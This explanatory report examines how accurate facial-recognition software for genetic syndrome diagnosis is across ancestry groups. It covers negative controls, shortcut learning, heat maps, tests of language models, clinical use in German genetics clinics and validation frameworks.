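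An image generator that took ancestry as an input could produce African faces with a disorder that its training images showed only in Europeans. But it would have to extrapolate how the disorder looks in Africans, which is what the recognition software needs to learn. Researchers would have to check the generated faces against images of real African patients, and if they had enough of those images, they could train the software on them directly.

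*GestaltMML* is the only paper on these methods that compares ancestry groups. It reports that adding clinical features, age, sex and ethnicity to the photograph narrowed the accuracy gap for under-represented ancestries. This is plausible, since identifying a heart defect or short stature doesn't depend on European norms for the face.

The recorded features may also make the task too easy. Doctors who already know the diagnosis may note the signs they expect to find. When the model receives the patient's ethnicity, it can learn which disorders each group has in GMDB. Some differences between groups reflect real disease frequencies, but others only reflect which clinics sent photographs.

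The developers trained one version of the model without useful text and another without useful photographs, which separates the contributions of text and photographs. To isolate the effect of ethnicity, they could remove or change only that word in the text and see whether the diagnosis changes. If changing a Kenyan patient's recorded ethnicity to "European" removed most of the text's benefit, the model would be relying on the label more than on the patient's symptoms.

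**Fairness-aware training.** Developers could also raise the weight of neglected groups during training or minimize the error in the worst-served group. No published study appears to have tried this by ancestry for facial diagnosis of syndromes. Liao and colleagues did use weights, but by disorder. For a disorder with *n* training images, when the rarest has *n*₀, each image gets the weight

*w* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *n*₀ / *n*

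An image of the rarest disorder can count at most twice as much as any other. The same limit applied to ancestry would make only a mild correction, because each sub-Saharan image in the mixed GMDB training set would need about 26 times the weight of a European one for the two groups to count equally.

GMDB records ancestry for 84% of its patients, so its developers could run such an experiment with existing photographs. Judging the result would be harder than training the model. With only 18 test images of patients with sub-Saharan African ancestry, measured accuracy has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so a developer who chose the model with the highest accuracy in its worst-performing group could easily be choosing one that scored well by chance.

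## Tests with unaffected faces and tests of what a model relies on

Developers can measure false alarms even when they have few African patients, because unaffected people are easy to find in any population. A clinic in Kinshasa, for example, could photograph several hundred healthy children as negative controls, run the photographs through the software and count the false alarms. Researchers can also probe a model by covering or changing part of a photograph and seeing how the output changes.

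### DeepGestalt on people without a syndrome

In 2020, Pantel and colleagues at Berlin's Charité hospital published *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)*, which they believe was the first systematic test of DeepGestalt on unaffected people. They collected 323 photographs of patients, mostly from the internet, with 19 for each of 17 syndromes. They matched each patient by age, sex and ethnicity with a person who had no known syndrome. About 83% of the patients were White.

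DeepGestalt did very well on the patients, with a top-10 accuracy of 91%. But it also returned a list of 30 syndromes for each unaffected person. Fragile X syndrome was on 82% of these lists, and 17 syndromes were each on more than half. DeepGestalt put fragile X in the top ten for all 19 patients who had it, but the likelihood ratio for finding it anywhere on the list is only 100 / 82 = 1.2, so its presence there is almost no evidence of the disorder.

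The size of the highest score was somewhat more informative. It averaged 0.47 for patients and 0.27 for controls, but the ranges overlapped heavily. One control scored 0.85, and one patient scored 0.08. The AUC was 0.72.

Pantel and colleagues improved on this by training a second classifier, a support vector machine, on DeepGestalt's output. Its input was a list of scores, one for each syndrome, with zero for any syndrome outside DeepGestalt's top 30. It could learn that a top 30 full of fragile X, Klinefelter, Rett and Angelman syndromes often comes from an unaffected face. The AUC rose to 0.89. The classifier flagged 244 of the 323 patients and 44 of the 323 controls, a likelihood ratio of 5.5. If 5% of the people tested had such a syndrome, a flagged person would have a 23% probability of having one. The classifier did worse on syndromes that DeepGestalt also suggests for healthy people,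 flagging only 7 of the 19 patients with Klinefelter syndrome.

The results by ethnicity depend on whether the test includes controls:

| | White | Other ethnicities |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 accuracy, patients only | 90% | 97% |
| AUC, highest DeepGestalt score | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUC, second classifier | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The software looks slightly better for people who are not White when judged on patients alone, but worse for them when controls and the second classifier are added. This is weak evidence of a real gap, because only about 50 of the patients were not White. The paper also gives the same confidence interval (0.62 to 0.83) for both AUCs in the right-hand column, so one of the intervals may be an error. The team seems to have trained a separate classifier for each group. If so, the one for other ethnicities learned from only about 100 photographs, which could lower its AUC even if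 DeepGestalt's scores were equally informative for everyone. Training one classifier on all the photographs and scoring the groups separately would avoid this problem.

The choice of controls probably also made the software look more accurate than it was. Doctors had to agree that a control's face did not suggest a syndrome. This excluded healthy people with unusual faces, who are the most likely to cause false alarms. If the doctors applied European norms, they may also have excluded some healthy people whose features are ordinary in their own population.

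### Three programs on the same controls

In the 2024 Berlin benchmark, *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*, Reiter and colleagues reused these 323 controls and compared them with 4,473 patients from three collections.

| Program | Median score, patients | Median score, controls | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGestalt (highest score) | 0.37–0.41 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
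| GestaltMatcher (highest score) | 0.39–0.43 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| D-Score | 0.96–0.99 | 0.07 | 0.86 |

GestaltMatcher could barely separate patients from healthy people. This is expected, because it finds the most similar faces in its gallery, and every face is fairly similar to some other face. The D-Score, which FDNA trained for this task, did best, as expected.

The controls also revealed a fault in the D-Score, which rose with age, especially among unaffected people. Reiter and colleagues suspect that the program, trained mostly on children, treats signs of aging as dysmorphism. A test on patients alone would have hidden this, because patients should score high and a rise with age would have looked like better performance. Males also scored higher than females in the matched set, among both patients and controls, but not in the larger set of GMDB patients.

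The AUC barely reflected the age effect: it was 0.87 for people under 21 and 0.86 for everyone. An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when a whole group's scores shift. Suppose two patients score 0.6 and 0.8, two controls score 0.2 and 0.4, and the model flags anyone who scores above 0.5. The AUC is 1 and there are no false alarms. If everyone in another population scores 0.15 higher, the AUC there is still 1, but the model flags one of the two controls. To detect such a shift between ancestries, researchers need to compare false-alarm rates at a fixed cutoff, which Reiter and colleagues did not set.

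The study's evidence on ancestry is limited. Of the controls, 273 were White (apparently of only European descent), 44 belonged to other groups and 6 were unclassified. Of all the photographs, including those of patients, 1,767 were of White people, 655 were of people from other groups and 2,374 were unclassified. The abstract reports that ethnicity did not appear to influence D-Scores, but the results section mentions strongly significant differences between White patients and others in GMDB. The main text gives neither the size nor the direction of these differences. They could come from a different mix of syndromes in each group, since D-Scores varied widely between syndromes.

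The 44 controls matter more than the patients for measuring false alarms, and there are too few of them. If 10% of White controls and 20% of the others were falsely flagged, a comparison of this size would miss the difference about half the time. The 44 also come from all non-European populations combined. The benchmark therefore can't explain the D-Score's low specificity in South Africa.

### Controls matched by ancestry

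Using controls in training can also prevent a model from learning a wrong rule. *PhenoScore* (Dingemans, Hinne and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that uses a photograph and a list of clinical features to estimate how well a patient fits one suspected syndrome. The researchers trained it on 711 patients with 40 syndromes, matching each patient with a control of similar age and the same sex and ethnicity from over 1,200 people seen at their clinic in Nijmegen. The controls all had some other neurodevelopmental disorder, like the African patients without Down syndrome in the Congolese experiment.

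If patients and controls are matched by ancestry, a model can't improve its accuracy by learning ancestry alone. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of patients and controls, and 90% of the patients but only half of the controls are European. A model that calls every European a patient and everyone else a control would be right 70% of the time without learning anything about the syndrome. In a matched set, it would be right 50% of the time.

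The opposite risk can arise when the controls are more varied in ancestry than the patients. In *Neural Networks for Classification and Image Generation of Aging in Genetic Syndromes* (Duong, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a network sorted faces into Williams syndrome, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, other genetic conditions and unaffected. The unaffected faces came from FairFace, a public collection with equal shares of six ethnic groups, only one of them White. If most of the patients were White, any other ancestry would have predicted "unaffected" in the training data, and the network could have learned to use ancestry as a shortcut and miss non-European patients.

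The network classified every unaffected test face correctly. It may have relied on a shortcut based on ancestry or the source of the pictures, or the task may have been easy. A strong shortcut is less likely because 15 of the network's 16 mistakes on 50 patients with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome were confusions with other genetic conditions. But the patients' ancestry was often missing from the data, so it is unclear how many of them could have revealed a shortcut.

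Matching has its own drawbacks. Dingemans and colleagues dropped any patient they could not match, and patients from groups that are rare at a Dutch clinic were presumably the hardest to match. Matching on ancestry also does not correct for the source of the photographs, which came from 105 publications for the patients and a single clinic for the controls. They therefore repeated the analysis with patients from the other syndromes as controls, and found no sign that the original controls had distorted the results.

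In this demanding test, the face contributed little for most syndromes. The median AUC was 0.58 from the face alone, 0.89 from the clinical features alone and 0.91 from both. PhenoScore's face network had never trained on patients, and many of the 40 syndromes have subtle facial features or few patients, so these results don't show that ancestry had inflated the results of other programs. For Koolen-de Vries syndrome, which had 63 patients, the face alone gave an AUC of 0.91.

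Equal treatment in training does not guarantee equal accuracy. Dingemans and colleagues saw no obvious difference between populations, but only about 70 of the patients in the study (10%) were of non-Western descent, fewer than two per syndrome.

### Which parts of the face a network uses

A heat map shows which parts of a photograph affect a network's answer. One way to make it is to cover a small square of the picture, see how much the score for the right syndrome falls, and repeat this across the whole face:

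importance of a square = score for the whole photograph − score with the square covered

Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, compared such maps with the eye movements of 22 clinicians. The clinicians looked at 16 faces, ten of them with a genetic condition, for seven seconds each. The team trained its own network because Face2Gene's data and code are not available. It measured the overlap between two maps as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The overlap was 0.15 between clinicians and the network, and 0.47 between clinicians and people without clinical training.

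Each map covered about 7% of the face, so a value of 0.15 means that roughly a quarter of each map overlapped with the other. Two patches of that size placed at random would share about 7% of their area, so the network and the clinicians agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

The low overlap does not show that the network had learned a wrong rule. Duong and colleagues (2024) point out that an expert may spot the decisive feature at once and spend the remaining seconds looking elsewhere. Sümer, Waikel and colleagues (2023), in *Region-based Saliency Explanations on the Recognition of Facial Genetic Syndromes*, add that overlap is a poor measure for faces because one region can contain several abnormal features of differing severity. They add up the importance within each region, such as the eyes or mouth, and compare the totals with the features clinicians have recorded. They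 found that heat maps often pick out the abnormal regions but may miss some relevant features. They also cite work showing that an accurate model's heat map may not reflect what the model uses.

Heat maps have a more basic limitation for detecting reliance on ancestry, because they show where a network finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If a heat map highlights the eyes in a photograph of a Thai child with Down syndrome, the network may be responding to a sign of the syndrome or to an eye shape common in Thailand. Heat maps can expose a reliance on hair or clothes, as they did in Guangdong, because those lie outside the features of interest, but ancestry and syndromes affect the same parts of the face.

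Comparing maps between groups might reveal more, and a 2022 study by Duong and colleagues did this for age. They averaged the maps of ten patients in each age group and measured the distance between two averages. To see what distances chance would produce, they shuffled the 20 patients into two random groups 100 times. They report that the network used significantly different features at different ages. However, they counted two groups as different unless the real distance was among the smallest 5%, whereas the usual test requires it to be among the largest 5%. In their example, the distance between infants and children with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome exceeded only 43 of the 100 shuffled distances, about what chance would give. With the usual criterion, the same method could compare African and European patients who have the same syndrome.

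Some programs avoid heat maps by working with named measurements. *FaceKit* reports 120 of them, so a doctor can see that a face stands out because of, say, the width of the nose. But its correction for a turned head depends on population averages. The correction requires the depth of each point on the face, and the program uses one table of average depths, calculated from GMDB images, for everyone. If a patient's nose projects less than the average in the table by 5% of the width of the face, a turn of 15 degrees shifts the corrected position of its tip by about 1.3% of that width. Only fully frontal pictures would avoid the error.

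### Changing one feature of a face

The best way to find out whether a feature affects a model is to change that feature and keep everything else the same. *Approximating facial expression effects on diagnostic accuracy via generative AI* describes such a test for smiling. Textbooks often portray people with Williams or Angelman syndrome as cheerful, and geneticists in the 2022 study had recognized Williams syndrome more often in smiling patients.

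The researchers first compared different patients, and their network recognized Williams syndrome in 92% of those who were smiling and 83% of the others. But the smiling patients might have had clearer features, so the team used an image generator to add or remove a smile in 32 photographs. They compared each altered picture with an unaltered one that had passed through the same generator, so that the generator's flaws would affect both. The network classified all the pictures, and 56 clinical geneticists each saw one version of every face.

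| Syndrome | Change | Network's average probability for the right syndrome | Geneticists' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelman | Smile removed | 73% → 60% | 41% → 36% |
| Williams | Smile removed | 98% → 99% | 66% → 53% |
| 22q11.2 deletion | Smile added | 94% → 85% | 61% → 50% |
| Noonan | Smile added | 88% → lower | 60% → 54% |

For Williams syndrome, the network's nine-point gap between smiling and unsmiling patients disappeared when it was tested on the same people with and without a smile. Either the gap came from other differences between the patients, or the eight Williams photographs were too easy for a smile to matter. Comparisons between ancestry groups are ambiguous in the same way, because they too involve different people. The geneticists did rely on the smile, and the drop in their accuracy was statistically significant for Williams and 22q11.2 deletion syndromes. In a separate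 experiment, ten clinicians looked at the mouth for about as long whether or not it was smiling, which is further evidence that looking time is a poor guide to what people use.

Artificially aged faces could serve in a similar test, but the 2022 study used them only as extra training data. Its generator produced pictures of the same invented patient at five ages. Adding these pictures raised the network's average accuracy from 87.1% to 90.4%, which amounts to four more correct answers among the 181 patients in the test. The researchers could have tested whether the network relies on age by comparing its scores for the same face at all five ages.

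Ancestry is much harder to alter in a photograph than a smile, because it affects the eyes, nose and lips, as the syndromes do. Nobody knows exactly what a Belgian patient with Noonan syndrome would look like with Congolese ancestry. Unaffected faces avoid this problem, because the right answer is "no syndrome" whatever the ancestry. Researchers could change the apparent ancestry of these faces and count how often each syndrome appears in the software's top ten suggestions. They could also alter only skin tone or lighting in patients' photographs. If the ranking changed, the software would be relying on something irrelevant to the diagnosis. A stable ranking would rule out skin tone as a source of ancestry bias, but not face shape.

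### Reading ancestry from a network's features

Hustinx and colleagues describe GestaltMatcher's face vectors as an encoding of dysmorphic features. To test whether the vectors also encode ancestry, researchers could train a simple classifier to predict patients' recorded ancestry from the vectors alone, then evaluate it on patients not used in training. GMDB records ancestry for most of its patients, but no one appears to have published this test for GestaltMatcher or DeepGestalt. The classifier would very probably succeed, since models can predict race even from chest X-rays.

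Reading ancestry from the network would not prove that the software makes more mistakes for some groups, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its ranking. Experiments on other medical images by Jones and Glocker and by Alloula and colleagues suggest that readable group membership is a risk factor, but they don't show how to calculate an accuracy gap from how readable ancestry is.

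A more informative test would remove the ancestry information and see whether the ranking changes. If *a* is a vector of length 1 that points from the average European face towards the average African one, the corrected version of a face *v* is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *a*)*a*

Suppose there are only two dimensions, the first for ancestry and the second for signs of a syndrome. An African patient with disorder A is at (1, 1), a European with A is at (−1, 1), and an African with disorder B is at (1, −0.5). The cosine distance from the first patient is 1 to the European with A and 0.68 to the African with B, so the software ranks B first. With the ancestry dimension removed, the distances become 0 and 2, and A ranks first. If many rankings in a real gallery improved this way, ancestry would have been distorting the search results.

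The correction could also do harm. Where a syndrome and an ancestry affect the face in similar ways, as with upslanting eyes, subtracting the effect of ancestry also removes part of the syndrome's effect. Ancestry may also be encoded in a more complicated way than one direction can capture, so an unchanged ranking would not prove that the software does not use ancestry.

### Language models and photographs they may have seen

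The question of what a model relies on arises again with general-purpose AI models that accept both text and images, because nobody trained them specifically on these diagnoses. *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B, on 4,746 GMDB photographs. Each model listed 50 possible diagnoses per face. The list included the right one for 15–16% of the 882 photographs from better-represented disorders and for under 1% of the 3,864 from disorders with fewer than six images. GestaltMatcher had ranked the right disorder first for over half of the patients in what appears to be the same set of 882.

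The team then gave the models another patient's photograph and scored the answers against the original patient's diagnosis. In these two conditions, an image model had drawn red circles to mark possible abnormalities. For the better-represented disorders, accuracy with the wrong face was still more than 90% of accuracy with the right one, so most of the correct answers depended little on the patient's face. The models' answers were mostly a few well-known syndromes. Five diagnoses accounted for 72–93% of each model's first suggestions, while the five most common true diagnoses made up only 17% of cases.

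On the rarest disorders, a random list of 50 disorders was correct 8% of the time, better than all three models. The comparison favored the random list because it was drawn from the 581 disorders in the test, whereas the models were not limited to those disorders. Song and colleagues also used models small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, with reasoning mode switched off, so the results do not show what the largest models can do.

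When the researchers supplied no photograph, every model declined to answer. This shows that the models detected the missing image, but not how well they would have scored by guessing common syndromes. Swapping the photographs tests this better, and a variant could test for reliance on ancestry. Researchers could replace a patient's photograph first with one of someone with the same ancestry but a different disorder, then with one of someone with the same disorder but a different ancestry. A model that relies on features of the syndrome should change its answer more after the first swap.

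Song and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen the test photographs during training, a problem known as contamination. Many GMDB pictures come from journal articles, and developers rarely disclose which pages they used. Contamination would raise the scores, so it cannot explain why these three models did so badly. It would be a serious problem for a model that did well, because the model could have memorized the article in which the photograph appeared.

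Contamination could also distort a comparison between ancestry groups. If journals have published more photographs of European patients than of others, a model that has memorized published cases will look more accurate for Europeans even if it is equally accurate on new faces from every group. Song and colleagues do not report accuracy by ancestry. Anyone who reports it using GMDB should score the unpublished photographs separately.

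## How genetics clinics use the software

A misleading list of syndromes harms a patient only if it changes what a doctor does, and few researchers have studied whether it does. In *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 publications on Face2Gene and found only one in which researchers had asked clinicians about their experience with it. They then interviewed 15 doctors.

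### What German geneticists say they do

All 15 interviewees worked in human genetics departments at university hospitals in six German cities. Ten used Face2Gene routinely, three used it occasionally, and two had tried it and stopped. The team had also invited pediatric departments, but only geneticists responded, so the interviews provide little evidence about doctors with less training in recognizing syndromes from facial features.

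Only two of the doctors opened the program while the patient was in the room. Nine used it later, before DNA testing, to form a first impression. Four ran it alongside the DNA test and combined the two results in their report, and three sometimes returned to it after the test to describe a case or assess a DNA finding. A poor ranking can therefore affect which test a doctor orders and how the doctor interprets the result.

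Doctors usually judge a patient's appearance themselves before using the software. Eleven of the 15 said that the patient's characteristics influenced whether they used it, and one "definitely" wanted to use it for patients who looked "noticeably dysmorphic". Software used this way can't help a patient whose doctor sees nothing unusual. In Lumaka's study, European clinicians called Congolese faces "clearly dysmorphic" less often than African clinicians did. If German geneticists have a similar threshold, they will never use the software on some African patients, however well its developers retrain it.

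The doctors described the suggestions as hints. "We would never make a diagnosis based on this alone without molecular correlation," one said, and everyone who used Face2Gene also ordered DNA tests. Another doctor found it most useful early in a career, because experienced doctors already have their own ideas, which it may then support. Five of the six residents used it routinely, compared with five of the nine senior doctors. The sample is small, but most of the residents had two years' experience or less, and they are probably the least likely to notice when a suggestion doesn't fit. Eight of the 15 doctors named excessive trust as a risk of AI.

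The article reports no comments about patients of non-European ancestry. Three doctors mentioned bias as a risk of AI in general, and six said that the training data would affect whether they accepted such a tool. The doctors may have had no chance to notice a problem. Suppose a doctor sees five African patients with supported syndromes in a year, and the software lists the right syndrome for 60% of such patients instead of 90%. It would still be right for at least four of the five in about one year out of three.

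Wenderott and colleagues list faster diagnosis among the program's benefits. Their interviews can show that doctors believe this, but the team did not measure how long any diagnosis took. One of the researchers, Hellen Lesmann, also led the GMDB paper.

The only earlier survey of users was part of a Canadian study by Marwaha and colleagues (2021), in which ten people answered six questions about Face2Gene a year after the clinic introduced it. According to Wenderott and colleagues, the respondents found it easy to use and helpful in making decisions, but had reservations about accuracy, consent, confidentiality and patient acceptance. Doctors can evidently find the program helpful even though its top ten suggestions omitted the correct diagnosis for more than 40% of patients in that study, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that it works well for every group.

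### Do doctors follow a wrong suggestion?

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) tested this with 31 medical geneticists. Each looked at 18 photographs and chose one of five syndromes or "unaffected" for each. They then saw the answer and probability given by a neural network that the team had trained, and could change their own answer. The researchers had picked the photographs so that the network was right on about two thirds of them.

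Among the 18 geneticists who saw only the network's answer, a correct answer raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 21. Some must have given up a correct diagnosis because the network gave a different one. In one case, the network classified a patient with Kabuki syndrome as having 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, with a probability of 89.5%. The other 13 geneticists also saw heat maps of the regions the network had used. Their confidence fell more when the network was wrong, but they lost almost as much accuracy (20.5 points).

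These figures allow a rough estimate of when such a program does more harm than good. If it is right for a share *a* of patients, the doctors' accuracy changes, in percentage points, by

19.0*a* − 21.3(1 − *a*)

The result is zero when *a* is about 53%. Rule T in the earlier example was right for 92% of patients in group A and 40% in group B. Doctors using such a program would gain about 16 points in group A and lose about 5 in group B.

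The harm is probably smaller in a real consultation than in this experiment. The geneticists had no medical history and had to choose one of six answers. Face2Gene offers 30 suggestions, and Ciancia and colleagues note that doctors can refine the list by entering other clinical features. The photographs that the network misclassified may also have been harder for people to classify. Sümer and colleagues do not report results by ancestry, so it is unknown whether doctors are more skeptical of suggestions for patients from populations that the software serves poorly.

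Doctors could also protect patients by ignoring the program when it contradicts them. A data scientist predicted this in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* (Hallowell, Badger and colleagues, 2022), which is based on interviews with 20 people who develop or work with facial phenotyping. This would limit the harm from wrong suggestions, but it would also lose correct ones that the doctor had not thought of. The experiment suggests that many geneticists do not ignore the program's disagreement, at least when they have only a photograph.

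### Facial scores combined with sequencing

Exome sequencing finds many genetic variants in every patient, and a laboratory must work out which, if any, explains the illness. The PEDIA method (prioritization of exome data by image analysis) helps by giving each gene separate scores for how damaging the patient's variant seems, how well the recorded clinical features fit a disorder of that gene, and how closely the patient's face resembles those of people with such a disorder. A classifier then combines the scores and ranks the genes.

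*PEDIA* (Hsieh, Mensah and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient with Coffin–Siris syndrome. The responsible gene ranked 27th on the DNA evidence alone, and DeepGestalt listed the syndrome third. Combining all the evidence put the gene first.

The team tested the method on 679 patients who already had a diagnosis. Most had no exome data, so the researchers inserted each patient's known variant into the exome of a healthy person. The German programme TRANSLATE NAMSE provided a more realistic test. *Next-generation phenotyping integrated in a national framework for patients with ultrarare disorders* (Schmidt, Danyel and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,577 patients who enrolled in the programme between 2018 and 2020 and had their own exomes sequenced. Of these, 224 agreed to facial analysis with GestaltMatcher, and 94 of the 224 received a diagnosis. The table shows how often the right gene was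 among the first ten.

| Evidence used | Simulated exomes, 679 patients | TRANSLATE NAMSE, 94 patients |
|---|---|---|
| DNA variant only | Under 45% | 48% |
| DNA variant and clinical features | 63–94%, depending on the matching program | 68% |
| DNA variant, clinical features and face | 99% | 82% |

In the German patients, facial analysis added 14 percentage points, or about 13 people. A later paper, *Enhancing Variant Prioritization in VarFish through On-Premise Computational Facial Analysis*, covers 163 patients from the programme, apparently the same 94 and another 69 diagnosed later. In this larger group, facial analysis added about 7 points, or 12 people. Unless the two analyses used different versions of the scores, facial analysis contributed almost nothing for the 69 additional patients.

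Both analyses measure where the right gene ranked in patients with a known diagnosis, not how many more patients received a diagnosis. Laboratories found a diagnosis more often in patients who had facial analysis (42%) than in those who did not (30%), but patients were not randomly assigned, and those who agreed to the analysis may have had more recognizable disorders. Individual cases provide better evidence of a benefit. A very high facial score for Koolen-de Vries syndrome helped the German team find a small deletion that is otherwise hard to detect. If the software had failed to recognize that face, the laboratory might have missed the deletion even after sequencing.

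Neither Hsieh and colleagues nor Schmidt and colleagues report accuracy by patients' ancestry. Hsieh and colleagues do state in their 2019 paper that ethnicity had little influence on PEDIA's performance, but they varied the ancestry of the healthy people whose exomes they used and kept each patient's photograph the same. This tested whether the method can handle the larger number of variants in African genomes, not whether it recognizes African faces. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that performance is best for Europeans because Europeans are best represented in the data.

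The German patients were also mostly European. Schmidt and colleagues estimated each patient's ancestry from DNA, so they could compare how much facial scores helped in each group. But the 94 diagnosed patients probably include too few non-Europeans for a firm answer.

Combining the facial score with other evidence should reduce the effect of bias in it. In the 2019 version, the DNA score had a relative weight of 0.44, the clinical features 0.25 and the face 0.31. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1, and the right gene scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 in that order. Its weighted total is 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a rival gene that scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If the software wrongly scores the face at 0.1 for the right gene, that gene's total falls to 0.58, below the rival's. A laboratory that checks the first ten genes would still find it, but a doctor who used the face alone might never consider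 the disorder.

### Missed suggestions and false ones

If the right syndrome is missing from the list, the doctor may test for something else or not test at all. The harm depends on which test comes next. A test of one gene or a small panel of genes can't find a disorder whose gene it doesn't cover. Exome sequencing can, so the diagnosis may only be delayed. Patients referred to German centers for rare diseases have had access to exome sequencing as a standard service since 2021, which gives them some protection when the software misses a syndrome.

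A false suggestion leads the doctor to test for the wrong disorder. The family waits for a result that is unlikely to help, and the clinic spends money it could have used for another child. An affected child may also wait longer for the right test, while an unaffected child goes through a needless test and the worry that comes with it.

Reducing missed diagnoses can increase false alarms. After Lumaka's team retrained Face2Gene on African patients, the program missed far fewer Africans with Down syndrome but wrongly suggested the syndrome for most of those without it. A clinic that recorded only missed diagnoses would have seen an improvement, even though many more children would have been sent for unnecessary tests. The D-Score's many false alarms in South Africa would also lead to unnecessary tests if doctors acted on them.

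None of these studies measured harm to patients by ancestry, such as whether African or Asian patients waited longer for a diagnosis or had more unnecessary tests because of the software. *Democratising or disrupting diagnosis* (Hallowell, Badger and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from the 20 interviews, discusses misdiagnosis, stigma and lost access to care as possible results of biased training data, but the interviews collected opinions, not patient outcomes. The accuracy gaps make such harm plausible but don't show how often it occurs.

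### The defense that the software only assists

Defenders of the software usually argue that a wrong suggestion leads to an unnecessary DNA test at most, because a doctor weighs the list against everything else about the patient and orders a test before making a diagnosis. This account of the doctor's role fits the German clinics fairly well, and Hallowell and colleagues conclude that doctors should use such tools only as an aid.

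A DNA test checks only the suggestions that someone decides to test. If the software leaves out the right syndrome and the doctor orders no test, no result will reveal the mistake. The test is also not always independent of the software. Sequencing often finds a variant whose effect is uncertain, and a laboratory may then use the facial match to help decide whether the variant caused the disorder (geneticists have begun to discuss facial scores as formal evidence for this). The same misreading of a face could then affect both the suggestion and its apparent confirmation.

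DNA testing is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but this safeguard is weakest where tests are scarce and clinics use the software to choose whom to test. Some of the people Hallowell and colleagues interviewed hoped the software would make specialist referral and DNA testing unnecessary for some patients. A clinical geneticist in Africa, where distance and cost keep many families from specialists, wanted to use machine learning to "screen or sift out patients". The researchers who studied Cornelia de Lange syndrome in Nigeria had already chosen people for sequencing by their facial scores.

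Suppose a DNA test finds the cause in 90% of affected children, and the software flags 90% of affected children in group A and 60% in group B. If every child has the test, doctors diagnose 90% of affected children in both groups. If only flagged children have it, they diagnose

A: 90% × 90% = 81%

B: 60% × 90% = 54%

The test is equally good for both groups, but the software has created a gap of 27 points.

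Supporters can reply that 54% is far better than nothing, which may be what children in group B would otherwise get. That is a good argument for using the software where the alternative is no specialist and no test, but a much weaker one where a local doctor could choose which children to test. African clinicians may recognize unusual features in African children that the software misses, so replacing their judgment could lower the number of diagnoses. A clinic with a fixed number of tests could check this by letting doctors choose half of the children and the software choose the other half, then comparing the number of diagnoses in each half. It would also need to test some children whom neither had chosen, to learn how many affected children both had missed.

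## Validation practices in clinical genetics and which errors they catch

Geneticists look for three kinds of evidence before they rely on a new DNA test. *ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests* (Palomaki, McClain and Haddow, 2005) describes them as part of a review process developed with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Analytic validity is how accurately and reliably a test reads the DNA, clinical validity is how well its result detects or predicts the disorder, and clinical utility is the good and harm that come from using it. Reviewers first define which patients the test is for and where doctors will use it. If FDNA had defined Face2Gene's scope as any patient in any clinic, a test set with two people listed as African would have looked inadequate from the start.

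For facial phenotyping software, analytic validity would mean that the program finds the face and gives similar answers for two photographs of the same person. Few studies test this directly, though Mishima and colleagues counted the patients whose faces Face2Gene failed to find. Most studies concern clinical validity, including the Berlin benchmark, *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*. The interviews by Wenderott and colleagues come closest to clinical utility, but they record what doctors think of the software, not what happened to their patients. The National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) calls randomized trials the ideal evidence of utility but accepts that weaker evidence may sometimes be enough. Nobody appears to have run such a trial of facial phenotyping software.

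The National Academies also distinguish internal validity (the study's design and conduct keep bias low) from external validity (the result applies to the population of interest). DeepGestalt's 91% may be a fair estimate for the patients whose photos Face2Gene's users were uploading at the time but a poor one for South African children.

The table shows which practices could have exposed four known errors, given enough patients.

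| Practice | Congo: missed Down syndrome | Congo: false alarms after retraining | South Africa: low top-10 accuracy | GMDB: gap on shared disorders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular confirmation | Not alone | Not alone | Not alone | Not alone |
| Local negative controls | No | Yes | No | No |
| Results by ancestry on shared disorders | Yes | Only with controls | Yes | Yes |
| Outside test sites | Yes | Only with controls | Yes | If they serve other populations |
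| Case-mix correction | No | No | In part | Yes |
| Calibrated evidence thresholds | No | Yes | No | No |
| Re-testing after updates | No | Only with controls | No | No |

### Confirmed diagnoses and their own ancestry gap

Molecular confirmation establishes a diagnosis without relying on anyone's impression of the face. Every African patient with Down syndrome in the Congolese experiment had molecular confirmation, so wrong diagnoses can't explain why Face2Gene missed most of them. But confirming diagnoses won't reveal an ancestry gap unless researchers compare results by ancestry, or false positives unless they also test people without the syndrome. Requiring confirmation also shrinks the sample. McDonald and colleagues could use only 36 of their 212 affected South African children to check Face2Gene's suggestions.

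DNA tests also produce fewer diagnoses in some populations. *Racial and ethnic disparities in diagnostic efficacy of comprehensive genetic testing* (Florentine, Rouse and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the records of 240 children with hearing loss at two hospitals in San Francisco and Oakland. All the children had the same test of about 150 genes. The test gave a definite diagnosis for 37% of White and Asian children but only 10% of Black and Hispanic children. After adjustment for severity, age of onset and other factors, the odds of a diagnosis were about a fifth as high for Black and Hispanic children (odds ratio 0.19, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.41).

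The laboratory found about as many rare variants per child in Black and Hispanic children as in the other children, but it could interpret fewer of them. It classed 15% of the variants in Black and Hispanic children as harmful or probably harmful, compared with 24% in the others. The researchers then used a program that predicts how a variant affects the protein without relying on earlier studies of patients. With this program, about 40% of the children in each group had a possible diagnosis. Such predictions are too weak to count as diagnoses, but they suggest that the gap comes largely from a lack of research on Black and Hispanic populations.

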